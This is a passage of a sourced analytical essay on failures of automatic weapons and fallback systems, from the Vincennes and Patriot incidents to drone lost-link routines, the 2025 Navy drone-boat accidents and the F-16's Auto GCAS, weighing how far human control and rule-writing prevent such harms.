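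Aegis is strong evidence for the delegation view because the person whose intention matters approves the rule, knows which region it is for and can see how it behaves there. But the simulator presented one target at a time, whereas Auto-Special is for attacks that leave no time to turn a key between shots. Trials with disabled weapons also test a rule only against peacetime traffic, as *Army of None* acknowledges.

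### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The airliner followed its normal route, which led towards the ship, and its transponder was working. The crew nevertheless became convinced it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. After their warnings on military and civilian frequencies went unanswered, the captain ordered them to fire. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

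People launched those missiles, not an automatic rule. The ship's equipment had supplied data that should have identified an airliner, but the crew misread it in the middle of a gun battle. Scharre thinks well-written doctrine would have prevented the launch, because software does not get overwhelmed by the amount of information. He is probably right about this flight, but his argument depends on a working transponder. A rule that spares aircraft with the right reply does not protect a friendly aircraft that cannot reply.

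The Navy spent heavily on studying how to prevent a repeat, and Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened since. A somewhat similar incident occurred in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

### Dhahran and the USS Jarrett, February 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

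To confirm that an object was a Scud, Patriot's computer predicted where it would be at the next radar scan and examined only a small window of sky around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, so a clock error moved the window. Patriot stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second since startup, which the software multiplied by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut off the digits that did not fit in its 24-bit registers.

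GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 such ticks, so the clock lost about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours the loss was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud covers more than 500 metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the window would move from the centre of the target:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
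|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts are based on an assumed missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The outcome would have been the same at either speed, because Patriot loses a Scud once the window has shifted by 50 per cent, after about 20 hours of running, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

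The designers had expected Patriot to move around Europe, stay only a few hours in one place and shoot at aircraft. In the Gulf, crews kept it at fixed sites for days. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its clock to zero.

The Army had most of the information it needed. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders declined to do the same because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials could have extrapolated to 50 per cent with simple arithmetic, but they did not, because they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without giving a number. The software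 reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The code was at fault, but the people in charge of it had two weeks to prevent the harm without changing it. Telling crews to restart every eight hours would have worked better than the warning they got.

On the same day, another automatic system fired at the wrong target off Kuwait. Phalanx, a self-contained radar and gun, is a ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles. The Navy text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* lists automatic and manual modes for it. By the usual account, an Iraqi missile was heading for the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was nearby with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired on the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. A rule that suits a ship sailing alone can be dangerous when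 friendly ships are nearby, because one of them may have released the target or may be just behind it.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings. The software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. Its criteria were broad, to cover the many types of these missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The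 inquiry concluded that much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been appropriate for this war.

The aircraft gave no IFF reply, probably because the transponder's power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could query the encrypted IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry held that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder with no power could not have sent that signal either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about other aircraft nearby.

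Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The inquiry gives about one minute to decide, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The exact number matters less than the inquiry's finding that, if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

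US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Defense Department's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The software had applied its criteria and the crew had followed their orders, but two people on their own side were still killed. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown before the war that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the crews' training never included the warnings.

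After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and only the standby setting had been preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

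The standby order was a sensible precaution, but it failed because the word "ready" had a different meaning in the software from the one the director intended. The director had either forgotten the operating state or never known it. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army also operated Patriot largely automatically, a method designed for heavy missile attacks. In thirty days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

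US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they made only eleven engagements in the whole campaign, so those two mistakes were 18 per cent of the total. If enemy missiles had been as common as friendly flights, the same error rate per friendly flight would have made mistakes a tiny share of engagements. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, and recommended safe return corridors for aircraft.

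### What Hawley found and the retraining he urged

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question led to the Patriot Vigilance project, which Hawley headed.

Hawley traces the trouble to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system from which engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode. Safeguard was built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate high risk. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and when it entered service the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in 1991 crews used it against Scuds, and the Army was delighted with the results. Afterwards it shortened crews' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced people. In a briefing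 quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has a stake in being proved right and may be too ready to find trouble. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions, and so did the Army's own board of inquiry, which criticised the crews' training as "rote drills".

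The Vigilance project recommended that soldiers make the final firing decision, with software and procedures that give them a real chance to disagree with the computer. Training should consist of hard and ambiguous cases, including ones in which the computer is wrong, and crews should learn from experience when to trust its classification and when to question it. Hawley also wanted crews to stay in their jobs longer, because the Army's usual rotation moved people on before they became proficient.

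The Army adopted part of this, adding scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But when it tested new Patriot software a few years after the war, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors similar to those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". He had complained before the test that the crews' preparation was inadequate. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not substantially longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

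The retraining has therefore never been fairly tested, and nobody knows how many errors it would prevent. Hawley has become less hopeful and now doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automatic system at all, a view that fits much laboratory work on attention. He also argues that when a crew lacks the training to question the computer, a system with an operator at the console is fully automatic in practice. If he is right, the Tornado case is a problem for anyone who would rely on a person's approval as the safeguard, because by the British account the crew launched that missile themselves.

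*Army of None* contrasts Patriot in 2003 with Aegis. Patriot crews could choose between a few modes, but other people had written the rules years before. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training decided to fire on the Tornado, whereas Galluch had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his Aegis ship. This favours the organisational view, but the comparison is imperfect because Aegis crews use their system daily at sea, while Patriot crews may watch a quiet screen for months. The Army therefore could not get the same results just by copying the Navy's rulebook, and Hawley doubts that the Army would insist on the necessary rigour.

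### Sorting the cases

| Case | What commanders wanted | What happened | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Shoot at aircraft attacking the ship | The crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | Human misreading; no automatic rule fired |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Intercept incoming Scuds | A rounding error moved the tracking window off the missile | The code did not carry out the rule |
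| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Shoot at missiles approaching the ship | The gun fired on a friendly ship's decoys | The rule met surroundings that its writers did not foresee |
| Tornado, 2003 | Shoot at Iraqi anti-radiation missiles | A returning jet met the criteria | The rule itself was wrong |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Prepare to fire, then look again | A launcher fired as soon as it was ready | A rule ran in the wrong operating state, on a false track |

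Some of these labels are debatable. The code at Dhahran might have been adequate for the few hours its designers had in mind, in which case "unforeseen surroundings" would be the better label. One could also call the rule on the Jarrett wrong, because ships often sail together and carry chaff.

Of the failures, the Tornado case best supports the delegation view, because narrower criteria might have saved the crew and someone could have written them before the war. It also shows how little a general claim of human control can mean. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) extends the delegation view to claim that people always control autonomous weapons because they design and deploy them. By that standard, people controlled the Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew. But different people wrote the criteria, positioned the battery, planned the aircraft's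 route and fired, and none of them foresaw the result. Deveraux's practical proposals are better than his definition. He wants the military to certify the people who plan and order such missions, and to make units work through a checklist of restrictions for each one. Such a checklist might have prompted someone to ask which anti-radiation missiles Iraq actually had.

### The attacks that these systems stopped

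Defenders of automatic air defence systems reply that a list of the systems' failures leaves out the attacks they defeated. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. At Dhahran, a single missed Scud killed 28 people in a barracks. A commander who weighed those deaths against the three in two aircraft that Patriot hit by mistake could reasonably prefer the automatic mode.

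The record from 1991 is weaker support, because the Dhahran battery might have missed even with a correct clock. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriot performed, between the Army, which published two studies on the question, and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

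All nine of Patriot's successes in 2003 came under its rule for ballistic missiles. US units made eleven engagements, and the other two hit friendly aircraft. One of these was fired at a false track under the same ballistic-missile rule. The other, against the Tornado, was the only time in the war that the rule for anti-radiation missiles led US units to fire. Judging Patriot as a whole therefore combines the results of a rule that worked well with those of a rule that did only harm.

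Commanders can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so by Hawley's account the order took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, where operators who trust the system too little may wait too long to let it fire.

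## Do fallbacks do what they were written to do?

Scripted fallbacks get far more use than rules for firing missiles, because uncrewed aircraft routinely lose their links and air-defence crews seldom fire. Most outages last a few seconds and do no harm, according to *War zones*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation based on more than 50,000 pages of US military accident reports and other records. Several pilots of the Predator, an armed drone, told investigators that they seldom got nervous until a link had been down for a few minutes. But most of what militaries publish about fallbacks concerns flights that ended in a crash or a scare.

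### From the first missed message to the ground

Two radio links connect a crew to its aircraft. The uplink carries commands, and the downlink returns data on the aircraft's position and systems. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), counts the loss of either as a lost link. If only the uplink fails, the crew can still monitor the aircraft but cannot steer it. Losing only the downlink leaves them able to send commands without seeing the result.

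The aircraft's computer can detect only that no valid message has arrived for a while, so engineers must choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost. A long timeout avoids needless interruptions, as on the imaginary patrol boat, but until it ends the aircraft continues on its last heading and nobody can turn it. Meanwhile, the radio keeps trying to reconnect, and the crew work through a checklist and may try another ground station. Some aircraft also switch their transponders to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link.

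After the timeout, a large military drone typically flies in circles. This keeps it near where people last saw it, and may also restore the link if a steep bank or fast descent broke the satellite connection.

If the link stays down, the aircraft follows a stored route, usually to its base. Fern, Rorie and Shively note in *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA simulation study, that a crew at the base can regain control through a line-of-sight radio link, which needs no satellite. They add that procedures vary widely between aircraft and missions. In the Predator, the pilot flying the mission enters the emergency route, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an aircraft lost in September 2017. A Predator may stay up for 20 hours while the weather changes, so the route can become outdated unless the pilot keeps updating it.

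Some aircraft can then land by themselves, and others circle until a crew takes over or the fuel runs out. A few fallbacks crash the aircraft on purpose. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes one such crash near Joint Base Balad in Iraq. In February 2009 an electrical failure cut off all communication with a Predator, and a stored "flight termination" routine shut down the engine. The crash destroyed the aircraft, worth about $4.5 million, and hurt nobody. The routine worked as written, and its designers may well have preferred a crash in the desert to an armed drone flying uncontrolled over a city.

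Operators who still have a link can make that last choice better than software can. In March 2012 a Navy drone helicopter could not lock on to the landing system of the frigate USS Simpson. After several approaches, its operators moved it a safe distance away and ditched it, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. The ship's crew recovered it that night. Without a link, the helicopter's software would have needed a stored rule for where to ditch relative to a moving ship.

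### Three aircraft that flew on

On 13 September 2009, a US crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, commanders sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile just short of Tajikistan. The Reaper's crew got the link back at the last minute and steered the damaged aircraft into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order to shoot came only after "exhausting all options". None of these accounts explains why the Reaper did not turn for home.

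On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, the type of drone helicopter later ditched beside the Simpson, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, but it flew north-west instead. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says it covered about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington.

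Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who headed the US-Canadian air defence command, later said his officers could either let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field, or shoot it down and risk hitting people below. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that the command was on the verge of launching F-16s when the operators regained control after 20 minutes, although Winnefeld said it was "not close" to shooting. The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station. The helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital.

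The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as its lost-link routine was about to start, and the routine did not run. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. Perhaps the late command cancelled the routine, as a restored link should, and nothing started it again when no further commands arrived.

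Race conditions are hard to find by flying the aircraft. If, for illustration, the routine were vulnerable for a tenth of a second and operators sent one command every ten seconds, a command would fall within the vulnerable moment in about 1 per cent of lost links. After 50 lost links, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that nobody had seen the fault. The Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Engineers would do better to test the transition directly, by sending commands at every possible instant around the timeout.

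The Navy restricted flights until it had corrected the software. The rule was sound but the code did not carry it out, so the case is little evidence against the delegation view. But a rarely triggered fault matters more when the communications link is poor. A year later, the Pentagon's chief operational tester reported that more than half of the Fire Scout's training and warship missions were incomplete, largely because of link problems, according to Breaking Defense (2011). The Navy's programme manager rejected much of the tester's report.

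On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a Shadow, an unarmed Army surveillance drone with a 20-foot wingspan, and lost contact with it almost at once. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) explains that its software should have sent it back to the launch site or kept it circling. The soldiers searched nearby and concluded that it had probably broken up, but it had flown east into New Mexico and then north for hours. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, with a wing missing.

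Stars and Stripes put the distance at about 630 miles, eight times the Shadow's official range of 77 miles. That range is the limit of its radio link. The aircraft can fly for nine hours, and it had a strong tailwind that day. Scharre thought it reasonable to suppose that the return programming had failed and the drone "just kept flying" on its last heading. Radar data only partly fit this explanation, because they show a 90-degree turn in New Mexico. The Army declined to give details while it investigated, and without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether the code, a setting or a broken part was to blame.

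Scharre also told the newspaper that no soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would keep walking to Colorado, and that a crewed aircraft would not do this unless the pilot "went crazy or defected". This may overstate how rarely pilots stray. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites FAA figures showing that aircraft had entered the restricted airspace around Washington roughly twice a day since September 2001. But an air traffic controller can usually reach a straying pilot by radio and tell him to turn round, whereas the Fire Scout was out of contact for 20 minutes.

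### Failures that take the fallback with them

A fallback needs a working computer, power and an airworthy aircraft. If one fault cuts the link and also disables any of these, the fallback cannot work. In November 2009 an armed Predator vanished 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar. Troops found the wreck five weeks later, seven miles from the base. Investigators traced the crash to a short-circuited alternator cable that caused a "catastrophic electrical failure".

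The same thing may have happened to other aircraft that nobody found. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* (2014) lists four Predators, all armed with Hellfire missiles, that disappeared between 2008 and 2011 after losing their links. Lightning apparently struck one. Two others disappeared in clear weather, with no sign of a mechanical problem or crew error. All four transponders stopped working, as they would after a complete loss of power. The Predator lost in September 2017 left just as little evidence. Its link failed within a minute of a routine crew change, and neither radar operators nor a nearby fighter could find it along its emergency route.

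The oldest of the four cases comes closest to an experiment. On 21 July 2008 a ground station in New Mexico lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan, so all three links failed together for a reason unrelated to the aircraft. When the power came back, two of the Predators were circling as programmed, and the crews regained control. The third never returned to base, although its crew had programmed it to do so. Investigators guessed that it had flown into bad weather. If so, it may have followed its stored instructions into weather that a pilot with a working link would have avoided.

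These losses qualify the Air Force's defence of its safety record. Inside Defense reports the service as saying that a lost link does not necessarily mean a loss of control, because crews program flight paths in advance. In July 2008, a lost link did not lead to a loss of control for two aircraft out of three.

### When the link comes back

A fallback must also end properly. On 22 August 2023, the pilot of a Reaper landing at Kanoya, Japan, meant to use the automatic landing system but landed the aircraft by hand because it was too high on its approach. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the timing of what followed to the second.

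| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch the runway, and the pilot moves his throttle lever to idle |
| 3 | The uplink fails, and the lost-link software sets full power to climb away |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 18 | The uplink returns, and the engine follows the pilot's lever back to idle |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the lever fully forward and raises the nose steeply |
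| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million. The lost-link software did what it was written to do, which was to get the aircraft away from the ground and from people until the link returned. The problem was the rule for ending the fallback, which immediately returned control to a lever that was still set for landing.

The board named two causes: the loss of the uplink, and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Reaper crews who handle take-offs and landings are supposed to match their throttle to what the software is doing or switch off the ground antenna, and they discuss this before every arrival. This crew also knew that the link had been having problems, because technicians had already replaced an antenna twice. These facts support the organisational view.

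The design was partly at fault too. One of the approved precautions is, oddly, for a crew that has just lost the link to stop it from coming back. The software could instead have kept flying the aircraft until the pilot confirmed that he was ready. The gun lock on the imaginary patrol boat works this way, since only the operator can release it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In March 2016 a Predator on a combat support mission crashed after its link failed and came back. Defense Daily's *Air Force Predator Crash Linked To Lost Datalink* (2017) reports that the ground control station had not alerted the crew that they were in control again.

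### How often fallbacks succeed

No armed force appears to publish a success rate for its fallbacks. The Post counted 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. In more than a quarter of the accidents it examined, the drone lost its link around the time of the crash. If that share holds for all 418, a little over 100 crashes involved a lost link. In some of them the fallback may have been irrelevant, for instance because the engine had already failed.

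Calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many times links failed and nothing bad happened. By 2014 US military drones had flown more than four million hours. If they lost a link for long enough to start a fallback once every 100 hours, there were about 40,000 such events, and roughly one in 400 coincided with a major crash. If it happened once every 1,000 hours, roughly one in 40 did. Commanders would plan very differently for those two rates, but we can't tell from the public record which is closer to the truth. Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because Army safety officials complained in 2013 that commanders were failing to report many drone mishaps.

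Rates for accidents of all kinds are better documented. The Predator had 13.7 of the most serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years. From 2009 the rate was 4.79, about 65 per cent lower, and Air Force officials attributed the fall to experience. The Reaper's rate over five years was 3.17, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter. If experience explains most of the improvement, the organisational view is right about accidents in general, but the figures do not show whether fallbacks became more reliable.

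### What air traffic controllers need to know

People outside the crew also have to cope with a fallback. When a drone loses its link, air traffic controllers must keep other aircraft away from it, so they need to know where it will go.

Fern and colleagues tested twelve retired air traffic controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, on a simulation of busy airspace in Southern California. Each worked ten 17-minute runs with ordinary traffic and one drone modelled on the Predator. The runs covered five scenarios. In one, nothing went wrong. In three, the drone lost its link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned course and returned to its earlier altitude. In the fifth, it lost oil pressure and made an emergency landing.

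The researchers expected sudden turns to cause trouble, but found no statistically significant effect on safety, efficiency or workload. Controllers let aircraft get too close to each other an average of 0.60 times per run. This average was highest (0.83) when the drone turned back after one minute and lowest (0.46) in the emergency landing. With 24 runs of each kind, that is about 20 lapses compared with 11. The difference could be due to chance, or to a real effect that a study of twelve people was too small to confirm.

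The simulated drone also always did what its programmers intended, and its operator contacted the controller promptly. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced controllers can handle a fallback that works. It provides little evidence of how they would handle a Fire Scout that heads for Washington when it should be flying home.

Thompson and colleagues tested timing with controllers who handle aircraft cruising between airports. The controllers learned the drone's lost-link route either one or four minutes after the 7400 code appeared, and the drone made its first turn either two or four minutes after that. The controllers could tolerate a four-minute wait for the route, though they preferred one minute. They wanted at least four minutes between learning the route and the turn. When they had only two, the drone often began to turn before they had entered its new route in the computer.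 They strongly preferred to get the route automatically on their screens rather than on paper or by voice.

The study recommends giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more minutes before the drone turns. A drone that turns back one minute after losing its link, as in one of NASA's versions, would go against that advice, even though NASA's controllers coped with it. For military users, though, six minutes of straight flight may be enough to cross a border or reach an enemy's air defences, since a drone flying at 110 knots, as NASA's simulated one did, would cover 11 nautical miles. A fallback that suits civilian controllers in California could be a poor choice over Afghanistan, and somebody has to remember to change it when the aircraft moves between regions.

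### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

A drone boat that stops as a fallback stays afloat, but it can drift into the way of other vessels. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. They drifted as obstacles to the other vessels in the exercise, and personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m.

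Idling protects people from a boat that may behave erratically, but it depends on other vessels seeing the boat and steering round it. It also works better for one boat than for a dozen that run the same software and stop together. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report quoted by the Journal of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

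In response to the press reports, Anduril publicly acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. But it called the failures isolated incidents among thousands of tests a year and accused its critics of picking facts to suit their case. Failures in testing are better than failures in war, but the sailors' complaint was about danger to people during the test.

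The next accident happened in June, near the naval base at Port Hueneme in California. Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, describes support vessels towing drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. One of the boats, which used software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly went into autonomous mode. In that mode, a rule required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped off with the tow line still attached, then crossed back and forth in front of the towboat.

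The rule could not be satisfied. It requires the two boats to be at least 80 metres apart, which is impossible if the tow line between them is shorter than that. On a 20-metre line, for example, the drone boat would still be 60 metres too close when the line was taut. More power would only drag the towboat along behind it at the same distance. If the software turned the drone boat to look for a clearer direction, the boat would swing along an arc and stay 20 metres from the towboat.

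That would account for much of what people saw, including the semicircles and the repeated bursts of speed. A line that pulls a small vessel sideways can roll it over, and the towboat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone boat. It then turned and came back towards the overturned vessel at speed, which the 80-metre rule cannot explain, because moving closer made the violation worse. Manson calls the reasons unclear. Another captain drove his boat between the two vessels, and a third towboat pulled the man out. He escaped serious injury, and the episode took three minutes.

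Such a rule can be impossible to obey even without a tow line. If it covers every object, including quays and moored boats, a drone boat has no permitted position in any channel narrower than 160 metres. Programmers need to specify what the boat does in that case. The right action depends on the boat's operating state. Cutting the engine caused the trouble in May but would have been right in June, when the boat was under tow and somebody else could move it out of the way.

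A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked autonomous mode. The programme added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently, and rival companies were to begin sharing safety lessons. These sensible organisational fixes make it less likely that autonomy will start while a boat is under tow, but they do not specify how the software should respond if that happens.

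L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed vehicles. A source quoted in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Reuters, 2025) blamed both this accident and another in July on a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. This suggests that the problem went beyond one mistaken message.

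In the July accident, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The stalled boat had depended on the second boat to avoid it. Saronic and BlackSea had each built one of the boats. Both companies and the Navy declined to comment.

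The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. According to Manson, the people in charge of the drone programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

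## Can a fallback be trusted to take control?

A lost-link routine starts when messages stop arriving, whether or not the aircraft is in danger. Engineers have had more success with fallbacks that start when a vehicle is about to exceed a physical limit. The best documented is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes control from a human pilot, and engineers now use the same design to restrain AI.

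In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recount that his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, repeatedly radioed him to recover. At the third call the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

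### How the system decides when to act

The F-16 carries a digital map of the terrain. Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the ground plus a safety buffer. The recovery is always to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5g. The pilot keeps control while the calculated path clears the terrain, however steep the dive. When the path no longer clears it, the system takes over, and it hands control back as soon as the jet is going to miss the ground.

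Auto GCAS predicts the recovery manoeuvre, so it can wait until almost the last moment at which that manoeuvre would still work. A simpler system that reacted to the jet's current path might take over while a pilot was deliberately pointing the nose at the ground to attack a target.

Engineers chose that moment using a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that a takeover would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. In the May 2016 dive, the aircraft fell at an average of at least 900 feet per second, so it would have fallen about another 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

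The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off. A setting for low flying shrinks the buffer, which gives less protection but fewer interruptions.

### Why avoiding the crash came third

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" (or "do not impede") and "prevent collisions". The first lets the pilot interrupt a recovery and forbids one during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or when a supporting system has failed. The second prevents the system from intervening in landings and lets the pilot switch it off.

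This order takes account of the risk that pilots will turn a collision-avoidance system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision coming, would probably make pilots do so. Suppose a cautious version could stop 98 per cent of crashes but annoyed half of all pilots into switching it off. It would stop only 49 per cent. A version that reacted later and could stop only 90 per cent, but that everyone left on, would save far more people. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system, and having an off switch increased their trust in it.

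"Do no harm" also covers cases where a normally sound manoeuvre would do damage. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically attached to another, and recommend a monitor that blocks sudden movement. Such a monitor could have held back the towed drone boat in June 2025.

### Saves and failures

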